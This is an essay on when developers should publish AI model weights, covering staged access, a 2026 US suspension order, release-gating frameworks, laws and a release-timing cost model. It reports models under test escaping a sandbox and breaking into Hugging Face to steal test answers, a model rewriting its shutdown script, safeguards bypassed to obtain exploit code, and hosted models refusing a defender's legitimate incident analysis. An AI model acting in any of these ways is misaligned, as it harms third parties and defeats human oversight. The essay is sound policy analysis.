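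By Seger's standard, the problem with staging is that a company decides alone. A company that publishes weights also decides alone, and nobody can reverse the choice it makes for everyone. Seger and her co-authors suggest that a body representing several groups could decide which researchers get access to a restricted model. But in a later podcast, Hear This Idea's *Elizabeth Seger on Open Source AI*, she expected publication to do more good than harm in the vast majority of cases.

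### Giving defenders a head start

Unequal access may be justified if the people who get a model first use it to protect everyone else. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) applies this idea to models' hacking skill and calls it "differential access." A developer first assesses how dangerous the model is, then considers which defenders could use it securely and how many other people depend on those defenders.

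A developer can promote the widest possible use of a low-risk model, including by publishing its weights. For a riskier model, it can check who its customers are and give some of them more freedom than others. It can limit the most dangerous models to a few defenders, or even keep them for itself and governments.

Under this plan, most people never use the model, but they benefit when defenders use it to fix flaws. Publishing the weights would give defenders and attackers the same tool on the same day.

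*Asymmetry by Design* also acknowledges the drawbacks. Defenders usually need to be more skilled to get more capable models, so small businesses get them last. Vetting takes time and discourages some defenders from applying. Attackers can steal a restricted model or use an open-weight one that is slightly behind. If a developer responds to the danger by refusing everyone, defenders may end up with worse tools than their attackers.

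The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* argues that restricting access to Mythos concentrates power in a few Silicon Valley companies while governments neglect making computer systems harder to attack. That neglect is more a budget problem than an access problem, since a government can restrict a model and also pay hospitals to replace old equipment. But the objection about power applies even if every partner is well chosen, because whoever grants access can also withdraw it.

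### The order of 12 June

Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. On 12 June, the US government ordered it to suspend access for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the letter cited national security without giving details. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive* noted at the time that the government had not released the text.

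Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later explained the cause. Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify several software flaws. In one case, it also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic then gave the same material to less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7. They found the same flaws, and every model Anthropic tested could write the exploit.

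If Anthropic is right, the order took Fable 5 away from honest users while leaving attackers other models that could do the same thing. Anthropic had an interest in playing down the problem, but anyone with access to those other models could repeat most of the comparison. Anthropic also says government testers agreed that Fable 5's safeguards were extraordinarily strong.

On 26 June the government let some US organizations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day, after 19 days offline. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time but also blocked harmless programming requests more often. Anthropic had also promised the government earlier access to future models that advance abilities relevant to national security. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after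 a two-week government standoff*, calls the outcome a fragile truce.

Foreign users had learned that Washington could cut off their access without warning. Mark Surman, Mozilla's president, wrote in Fortune (2026) that this had unnerved governments and companies around the world. He pointed to Canada, whose national AI strategy prioritizes open-source AI. Surman has an interest in the argument because Mozilla promotes open-source AI, but the concern is reasonable.

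A hospital in France with its own copy of Fable 5 could have kept using it throughout June, but without the new filter or any of the other filters Anthropic runs on its own computers.

Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, argues in *Is Open-Source AI Really the Dangerous Path?* (2026) that the power to revoke access is mostly an illusion. He says a developer can cut off only its own customers, and the people it fears were never customers. He goes too far, because criminals do use hosted models through fake accounts and resellers. But he is right that an order to an American company cannot disable a Chinese model that people have already downloaded.

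Anthropic itself wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in law and based on technical facts. The June order showed how much that process matters, since it was issued in an unpublished letter and cut off a product for what Anthropic says were hundreds of millions of people.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

A month later, Hugging Face discovered that an AI agent had broken into its systems. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how a malicious dataset let the agent run code on one of the company's machines. The agent then collected credentials and moved through several internal clusters over a weekend.

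To reconstruct the attack, the security team had to analyze a log of more than 17,000 events. They first tried hosted models, including one from a leading American company, according to Fortune (2026). But the log was full of real attack commands, and the models' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish a defender from an attacker.

The team then ran Zhipu's open-weight GLM-5.2 on Hugging Face's own machines. With its help, the work took hours instead of the usual days. The log, including the credentials it mentioned, never left the company.

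On 21 July OpenAI (2026) disclosed that the intruder had been its own models. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, with some safeguards deliberately turned off. The models escaped from the test environment and broke into Hugging Face to steal the answers. OpenAI had never intended to release the second model, but withholding its weights did not protect Hugging Face.

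OpenAI then added Hugging Face to Trusted Access for Cyber, its program for vetted defenders. That should help in a future attack, but a vetting program works in an emergency only if the victim joined beforehand. Hugging Face advises defenders to have a capable model tested and ready on their own machines. It also wrote that its experience was not an argument against safeguards on hosted models.

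The advice suits organizations that have the hardware. A small clinic would probably have to rely on a security firm or a hosted model.

The incident is good evidence that defenders need some capable open-weight model, but much weaker evidence for publishing the best models on the day they are announced. GLM-5.2 was good enough for this investigation even though it was about four months behind the leading closed models at hacking.

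David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, thought American models should face fewer restrictions, since Chinese models would do the same work. SiliconANGLE (2026) quotes him accusing the leading closed labs of wanting the government to "eliminate their open source competition."

### The letter and Anthropic's answer

On 20 July, Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) reported that the Trump administration was considering a ban on open-source models. Four days later, 25 organizations, including Microsoft, Meta, Hugging Face and Mozilla, published Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a letter opposing restrictions. Google and OpenAI signed over the weekend. Anthropic was then the only frontier lab that had declined, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island*.

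The signatories argue that open weights let a business choose a cheaper model, keep control of its data and avoid depending on one supplier. They warn that if everyone relies on a few closed models, a failure in one could cause widespread damage. They also admit that developers lose control of published weights and that modified copies are hard to trace.

In a reply that Anthropic published a few days later, Dario Amodei said the company had never advocated a ban. His greatest fear is that an authoritarian government will build stronger models than the United States has. This fear does not depend on whether that government publishes the weights, since the most dangerous model might be one it trains in secret for its army. He therefore wants tighter controls on chip sales to China and a crackdown on large-scale distillation.

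| Question | Signatories of the letter | Amodei |
|---|---|---|
| Should governments ban open weights? | No | No |
| Do open weights help competition? | Yes | Yes, at least for some uses |
| Do they give customers more control? | Yes | Yes |
| How should the law treat distillation? | Target unlawful copying and leave ordinary uses alone | Target industrial-scale copying |
| Do they make safeguards easier to develop? | Yes, because more people can test and improve them | Not necessarily |
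| Does broad access favor defenders? | They expect so | The opposite is at least as likely |

The dispute was therefore narrower than it appeared. The last two questions are factual, but both sides answered them largely by analogy, Amodei to vaccines and the signatories to open-source software.

Seger and her co-authors had already explained why the software analogy may fail. Programmers can usually fix a software flaw completely and send the fix out automatically, but harmful behavior in a model may have no clean fix. A software patch also usually protects the person who installs it, whereas users may refuse an update meant to stop a model from doing something they want.

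Most of the companies also had money at stake. Artzi (2026), in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, argues that such interests have taken over the debate. Artzi, a Cornell professor who also works for Google DeepMind, acknowledges that academic research, including his own, depends on open models.

Anthropic, which investors valued at $965 billion in May 2026, sells hosted access, and cheap rivals threaten the prices it can charge. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reports that companies were moving from premium models to cheaper Chinese ones even before Kimi K3.

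Nvidia wants to sell chips. Semafor's *Kimi K3 threatens AI business models* (2026) estimates that the most capable version of Kimi K3 needs several million dollars' worth of Nvidia chips. Artzi adds that Nvidia is safer with many customers too small to design their own chips. Hugging Face depends on people sharing models, and many of the other signatories build products on models and would like to pay less for them.

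OpenAI's and Google's decisions to sign are harder to explain, because both companies also sell hosted access. But they gave up little by signing, and OpenAI had just admitted that its models had broken into Hugging Face. Amodei's opposition to a ban is stronger evidence of a position taken against commercial interest, because a ban on Chinese models would have protected Anthropic's sales.

### Compulsory publication on the first day

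On 12 September, Amodei called for slowing the development of frontier AI. Jake Gold, an engineer who builds AI infrastructure, replied the same day in *An open letter to Dario* (2026). He proposed a law requiring companies to publish the weights of any model they offer to the public. Anthropic would have to publish Fable's weights on launch day, and OpenAI would have to do the same with Astra. Internal and research models would be exempt.

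Gold argues that other regulations end up protecting the largest labs, because these labs help write the rules and can afford the lawyers needed to comply. Gold says a rule about weights would leave nothing to "game or dodge."

Gold expects the law to slow frontier development but doesn't explain how. The law would most likely do so by reducing the return on investment. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who now works at OpenAI, made a related claim in July. He called open-weight models "inherently decelerationist," arguing that they discourage investment in frontier models, according to Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026). Interconnects' *Kimi K3* notes that Ball personally supports open models.

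A published model still costs money to run, as Stratechery's *Who's Afraid of Chinese Models?* points out, but other companies can sell it without paying to develop it.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a lab spends $1 billion developing a model. It charges a dollar for a batch of answers that costs 50 cents to produce, so it recovers the billion after selling two billion batches. If the lab has to publish the weights, cloud companies can offer the same answers, and competition might cut the price to 60 cents. The lab would then earn 10 cents a batch and need to sell ten billion batches to recover the same amount. Lower prices would increase sales, but perhaps not fivefold.

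Some evidence fits this account. Krikorian cites Mozilla's estimate that open models account for about a third of the world's AI work but about 4% of the revenue. Meta, once the best-known American publisher of weights, introduced Muse Spark in 2026 without downloadable weights.

Moonshot, Zhipu and Amazon continue to train large models and publish them. Amazon can profit by renting out computers to run Ergo. Artzi suspects that Chinese labs receive state support, and notes that if they rely on distillation, closed labs are paying for part of the Chinese labs' progress. In that case, a law that cut closed labs' income would eventually slow the open-weight developers too.

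Investors gave Anthropic its enormous valuation when open-weight models were only about four months behind on Epoch AI's general index, so the prospect of a rival catching up within months has not stopped investment. But Gold's law would cut those months to zero, which would probably deter investors much more.

Compulsory openness could also affect prices in unexpected ways. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a mathematical model with two developers, one of which enters later, and a business that adapts their AI models for its own application. With practice, the business gets better at adapting the first developer's model, which gives it a reason to stay with that developer.

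When this learning is strong enough, the first developer charges a low fee at the start to build the business's loyalty. A law requiring full openness makes switching so attractive that the developer stops trying to keep the business as a customer and charges a high fee while it can. The business may then do less with the model, and society loses if the later gains from easier switching don't make up for this. The problem can disappear if the business can use what it has learned with any model.

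Xu and colleagues hold model quality fixed, so their result does not show how fast AI would advance. Their first developer can also raise its fee, which would be difficult if every cloud company had the same weights and could undercut it.

### Keeping the best models internal

Gold's exemption for internal models would give labs an easy way around the law. A lab could keep its best model to itself and sell what the model produces, such as software, drug designs or security audits. It could also use the model to develop the next one while publishing only weaker versions. OpenAI has already announced a major mathematical result from a model that no customer could use. The law would slow the improvement of public models but might not slow the labs' private ones.

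Labs would still need money to train internal models, and Gold's law would reduce the income of those that depend on selling access. Google and Amazon could fund training from their other businesses more easily than Anthropic could. So even if the law slowed development, it might leave frontier models in the hands of the largest technology companies and governments, which is a poor result for anyone worried about concentrated power.

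The law would also have to define what counts as an offer to the public. A lab could sell its best model by private contract to a few hundred large customers and argue that it had never offered the model to the public. Small businesses that can now subscribe to a leading model would then have to use an older or weaker one. If the law also covered private contracts, a developer could no longer give a dangerous model to vetted defenders without giving it to everyone.

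If the rule had led Anthropic to publish Fable 5's weights on 9 June, attackers would have had a model of Mythos 5's class without the hosted version's filters, 80 days before Zhipu published GLM-5.3. More likely, Anthropic would have kept Fable 5 from the public altogether.

If American labs published a frontier model, foreign rivals could start from its weights on the first day instead of spending months catching up. Gold's law might therefore slow the leading labs while speeding up those behind them. It would slow AI development as a whole only if the leaders lost enough income to train less, both in public and in private, and their rivals could not make up the difference.

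## How should the release date be decided?

Gold's law would make the release date automatic. Other proposals make the date depend on the model's test results. They differ on which results should delay publication, who should judge those results, and what should end the delay.

*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel of the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, 2025) proposes that developers share a model only as widely as they can show to be safe. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues at Zhipu and the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI, 2026) sorts models into green, yellow and red zones. DeepSeek has gone further by adopting a policy for its own releases, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026). In the July statement Anthropic published, Dario Amodei calls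 for compulsory pre-release tests of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

| Proposal | What triggers a delay | Who judges | What ends the delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Özcan and colleagues | Too little evidence that the developer can control the risks | AI safety institutes set the thresholds | Evidence that release is safe |
| Tse and colleagues | A yellow or red rating | The developer, with outside auditors for the strongest models | A better rating |
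| DeepSeek | Matching the best open-weight model in any of four dangers | Its own ethics committee | The committee's approval |
| Amodei | Enough ability to require testing | Not specified | Passing the tests |

### What should trigger a delay?

DeepSeek compares each new model with the best open-weight model and the leading closed ones. It does this separately for hacking, chemical and biological weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of human control, because a model that is mediocre overall may still lead in one of these areas. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) describes the three resulting levels.

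An L1 model is weaker than the best open-weight model, and DeepSeek can publish it after standard checks. An L2 model is at least as strong as the best open-weight model but weaker than the leading closed models. In that case, DeepSeek must reduce the risks, test the model without its outer safeguards, consider a phased release and get the ethics committee's approval. An L3 model matches the leading closed models. DeepSeek may publish its weights only if it has documented a margin between the remaining risk and its red lines, which mark outcomes it considers unacceptable.

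GLM-5.3 would probably have been an L2 model in August, since it was the best open-weight model at hacking but trailed the leading closed models at building exploits. Under DeepSeek's policy, Zhipu would have needed a committee's approval but would not have had to wait a fixed period.

Comparing models is easier than defining an absolute limit, but it can miss a danger that grows in small steps, as Wallace and colleagues warned. DeepSeek's red lines could catch such a danger at L2 and L3, but an L1 model does not need a red-line analysis, even if the stronger open-weight model someone else published was already too dangerous.

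Özcan and colleagues prefer thresholds that apply to every developer. In their example from 2025, Anthropic warned that Claude Opus 4 might help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. DeepSeek's updated R1, which anyone could download, scored higher than Opus 4 on general benchmarks. Those benchmarks don't measure knowledge of weapons, so R1 may have been less dangerous, but there was no common standard for comparing their risks.

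Tse and colleagues argue that the threshold for publishing a model's weights should be lower than the threshold for hosting it, because users can remove the safeguards from published weights and share the altered copy with people who lack the skill to remove them. They want developers to test for the worst case, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, and to repeat the relevant tests whenever the training, tools or form of release changes.

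Their framework leaves out loss of control because they see no substantial evidence that publishing weights makes it worse. DeepSeek's decision to include it looks wiser. ChinaTechNews reports that in a recent Concordia AI test, a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script 40% of the time without the provider's filters and 12% of the time with them. This is only one test, but it suggests that hosting a model can suppress some of this behavior.

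### Who should judge?

刘 (2026) reports in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* that DeepSeek's committee has at least seven members, drawn from management and from teams such as safety, law and product. It can also invite outside experts. The staff who evaluate a model must be independent of those who manage its release. But the company relies on expert judgment instead of numerical limits, and it has not promised to publish its full analysis of the safety margin for its strongest models. 刘 thinks it is not yet clear whether companies will keep these kinds of commitments when safety conflicts with profit.

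Zhipu's handling of GLM-5.3 illustrates the problem with letting developers judge themselves. Tse and colleagues cite the release as good practice because vetted partners tried the model first and Zhipu finished its safety evaluations before publishing the weights. However, three of the framework's eight contributors work for Zhipu. CAISI's assessment came later, and nobody outside the company could have postponed the release. Even under the framework, an outside audit would have been a firm expectation only if GLM-5.3 had surpassed the best closed models.

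Compulsory testing would give someone other than the developer a say in the release date, although Amodei has not specified who would run the tests or what would count as passing. The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* reports that OpenAI has asked Congress for something similar, including independent assessment and "pre-deployment evaluation gates." It adds that the EU had just agreed to scale back comparable rules.

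White House adviser David Sacks calls such an agency "a DMV for AI," after the American offices that issue driving licences. Fortune (2026) quotes him warning that models would wait in long queues and that the United States would fall behind China, which would not accept the same limits. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reports that Sacks and other critics also object that large companies could use safety rules to keep smaller competitors from releasing models.

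Amodei would exempt models below a capability threshold, which would protect most start-ups and universities but not a small company whose model crosses it. The wait for an assessment would depend mainly on the agency's budget. CAISI published its findings on GLM-5.3 less than three weeks after the weights came out, so a single assessment need not take long.

Sacks's point about China is harder to answer. Amodei agrees that testing would have to be global to work, and he thinks China might cooperate at least on preventing biological weapons, because they threaten China too. Without an agreement, American tests might delay an American model while a Chinese developer published an equally capable one.

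### What should end the delay?

Özcan and colleagues put the burden of proof on the developer and write that a model nobody can release safely "must not be released at all." But the developer may be unable to prove safety. Zhang quotes David Krueger, a machine learning professor at the Canadian institute Mila, who told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that current tests can show that a system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe." If Krueger is right, a strict version of the rule would keep every capable model's weights private forever. To avoid this, an institute would have to decide how much risk to accept, and Özcan and colleagues do not suggest a level.

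They do suggest ways to let people use a model in the meantime. Researchers with suitable credentials could apply to download it, as they do for medical data from the UK Biobank. Others could use a sandbox, a closed environment for experiments that does not expose the weights. The sandbox is safer because downloaded weights can leak, as LLaMA's did.

Tse and colleagues make the decision depend partly on how well society can withstand misuse. A model that finds software flaws could be too dangerous to release in April but acceptable in September, after defenders have patched those flaws. This gives the developer a concrete reason to wait and a way to tell when it no longer applies.

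Under DeepSeek's policy, the wait can end when another company publishes a stronger model, because an L2 model then becomes an L1 model even though its weights haven't changed. 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026) adds that DeepSeek may respond to an unacceptable risk by pausing the release, switching to another version or removing the dangerous ability.

None of the four proposals limits how long a developer can wait. A simple remedy would be for the developer to announce a date by which it will either publish the weights or explain why it still cannot.

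### What the law requires at release

The EU AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act mostly require tests and documents, and do not set a date when developers may or must publish weights.

Article 53 of the EU AI Act excuses open-source models from some paperwork, but not models with "systemic risk," a category presumed to include any general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Under Article 55, the provider of such a model must test it (including by trying to make it misbehave), reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and secure it against theft. The provider must also notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the threshold or of learning that it will. According to the Act's preamble, early notice is especially important for models that will be open-source, because compliance is harder to ensure after release.

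The EU's voluntary Code of Practice comes closest to a rule about timing. The European Commission (2025) offers its safety chapter as one way for providers of these models to comply with the Act. Signatories to that chapter promise to release a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. The Commission can demand that a provider restrict or recall a model, but a recall would not reach copies already downloaded.

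SB 53 covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. They must publish a report on each new model no later than the day they make it available, which includes letting others copy or modify it. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish and follow a safety framework, and their reports must summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk and explain how much outside evaluators were involved.

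New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, imposes similar duties. The version the legislature passed in 2025 would have banned large developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but later amendments removed that ban.

Thresholds based on training computation can miss efficient models. DeepSeek-V3.2 nearly matched Grok 4 on Epoch AI's index, with less than half the training computation needed to reach the EU's threshold. The Commission can still add such a model to the systemic-risk category by a separate decision, but SB 53 would not apply to it.

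Most of the leading open-weight developers are Chinese. According to Özcan and colleagues, China's 2023 rules on generative AI apply to open and closed models but focus on content, intellectual property and users' rights.

### From monitoring to exemption in the United States

In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Commerce Department, advised the government not to restrict open-weight models yet, because it found too little evidence to justify doing so. It wanted officials to monitor the models, keep collecting evidence and be ready to act. Zhang points out that the NTIA and the UK's AISI both recognized restricting releases as one of the strongest safeguards, but that there is still no clear mechanism for deciding when to use it.

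The NTIA was responding to an order by President Biden, which President Trump rescinded in January 2025. On 1 June 2026, Trump issued his own order, titled Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security. In it, he asks developers to give the government access to models before release but does not compel them (Quartz, 2026). OpenAI published a proposal for federal rules the day after the order (Khan, 2026, *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*).

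In August the White House showed AI companies how the reviews would work. *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (第一财经, 2026), citing people familiar with the matter, reports that the government wants to review only closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking skills. That article and *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) both report that American open-weight models are exempt.

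The exemption is backwards because it spares open-weight models from government review even though, unlike the models the government does review, they can't be withdrawn after release. Its defenders could argue that American open-weight models are too far behind to add much danger, and Ergo was 175 days behind on Raschka's measure when Amazon published it. But the exemption depends on how a company releases a model, not on what the model can do, so as reported it would also apply to a company that published the weights of the best hacking model in the world.

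A Senate bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, would close this gap by counting an open-source release as a deployment. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) argues that the question of what to do about open-weight models has received surprisingly little attention, and that the government should make developing safer ones a national priority.

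### How reproducibility changes the decision

A developer can narrow the choice by considering how reproducible its work is. A delay harms science less if outsiders can check the developer's claims without the weights. But it protects people for less time if others can build an equal model before defenders finish the work that the delay is for.

| | Others can soon build an equal model | Others cannot soon build one |
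|---|---|---|
| Outsiders can check the claims without the weights | Publish early | Offer hosted access and keep the weights for now |
| Outsiders need the weights to check the claims | Publish on the first day | Give researchers access first and the public later |

Neither question measures how much harm the model could do, so a serious danger can override every answer in the table.

The case for publishing the weights on the first day is strongest when outsiders need them and others will soon have an equal model. Even then, the few weeks before that model appears could be long enough for someone to cause irreversible harm, such as by releasing a virus. A developer with evidence of such a danger should withhold the weights until the danger has passed, and let researchers test the model on the developer's computers in the meantime.

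When outsiders can check the claims without the weights and rivals are far behind, a delay does little harm to science and can protect people for a long time. But if tests find no serious danger, a delay protects no one, and the developer has little reason to wait when users would benefit from the weights. If the danger is extreme, even hosted access may be too risky, and this may be true of the models that found the undisclosed weaknesses in cryptography.

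Delaying the release of a model's weights achieves little when rivals are close behind, and it does little harm to science when the claims about the model are easy to check. When both are true, demand from businesses that want their own copies is reason enough to publish. A dangerous model may still justify a short delay, which gives the developer time to fix at least the worst flaws.

The release date is hardest to decide when outside researchers need the weights and nobody else can soon build an equal model. Delaying release then harms science the most but may also benefit the public the most. Giving researchers access first reduces the harm to science, and the severity of the danger should determine how many get access and on what terms.

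### Three invented models

Suppose a developer has built a language model with 3 billion weights that summarizes messages on a phone. People can already download several models that are just as good, and tests of the model without safeguards find nothing dangerous that those models cannot also do. Anyone can check its scores through a website. The developer should publish the weights on the day it announces the model, because withholding them would protect nobody.

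The answer changes if the developer has also trained this model to attack phones, and it does this better than any downloadable model. Its small size would then make it more dangerous, because attackers could run it cheaply on almost any machine. The developer should fix the flaws it exploits, or remove the model's ability to attack phones, before publishing the weights.

Suppose a protein model predicts how new drugs attach to their targets. The developer's website accepts only a fixed list of molecules, so outsiders need the weights to test the paper's main claim. Rivals could build an equally good model in six months. If specialists find no way to misuse the developer's model, the developer should publish the weights with the paper.

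Suppose instead the specialists find that the model can redesign a known toxin so that companies that make DNA to order no longer recognize it. These companies need four months to update their screening. Since rivals need six to catch up, a delay can protect people until the update is finished. The developer should withhold the weights for those four months and let scientists submit any molecule to the website, with checks for toxins. Outsiders could then test the claim about drugs without the weights, although they could not retrain the model.

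The last model writes working exploits. Outsiders can check its ability through supervised hosted access, because an exploit either works or fails. Assume publishing on the first day would cause $10 million a day in extra damage, and that this figure halves every 55 days as organizations install patches. Each day of waiting costs businesses and researchers $1 million in lost use. A rival will publish an equally capable model on day 150.

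The developer should wait as long as one more day prevents more damage than it costs. After t days, the damage prevented per day, in millions of dollars, is

10 × 2^(−t/55).

This falls to 5 on day 55 and to about 1.5 on day 150. It would reach 1 around day 183, but the rival's release comes first and ends the benefit of waiting. The developer should therefore publish on day 150. The next table changes only the date of the rival's release.

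| Rival publishes an equal model | Best day to publish | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Day 30 | Day 30 | Waiting no longer protects anyone |
| Day 150 | Day 150 | Waiting no longer protects anyone |
| Day 300 | About day 183 | Patches have made waiting cost more than it saves |

A real developer would have only rough estimates of these figures, and an average of $10 million a day could include a small chance of a disaster, which would justify more caution. If the rival uses the same rule and faces the same costs, it will also wait, and neither company will publish before about day 183. When the developer announces the model, it cannot promise an exact release date because it cannot know what the rival will do. But it can promise to publish on day 183 or when an equal open-weight model appears, whichever comes first.
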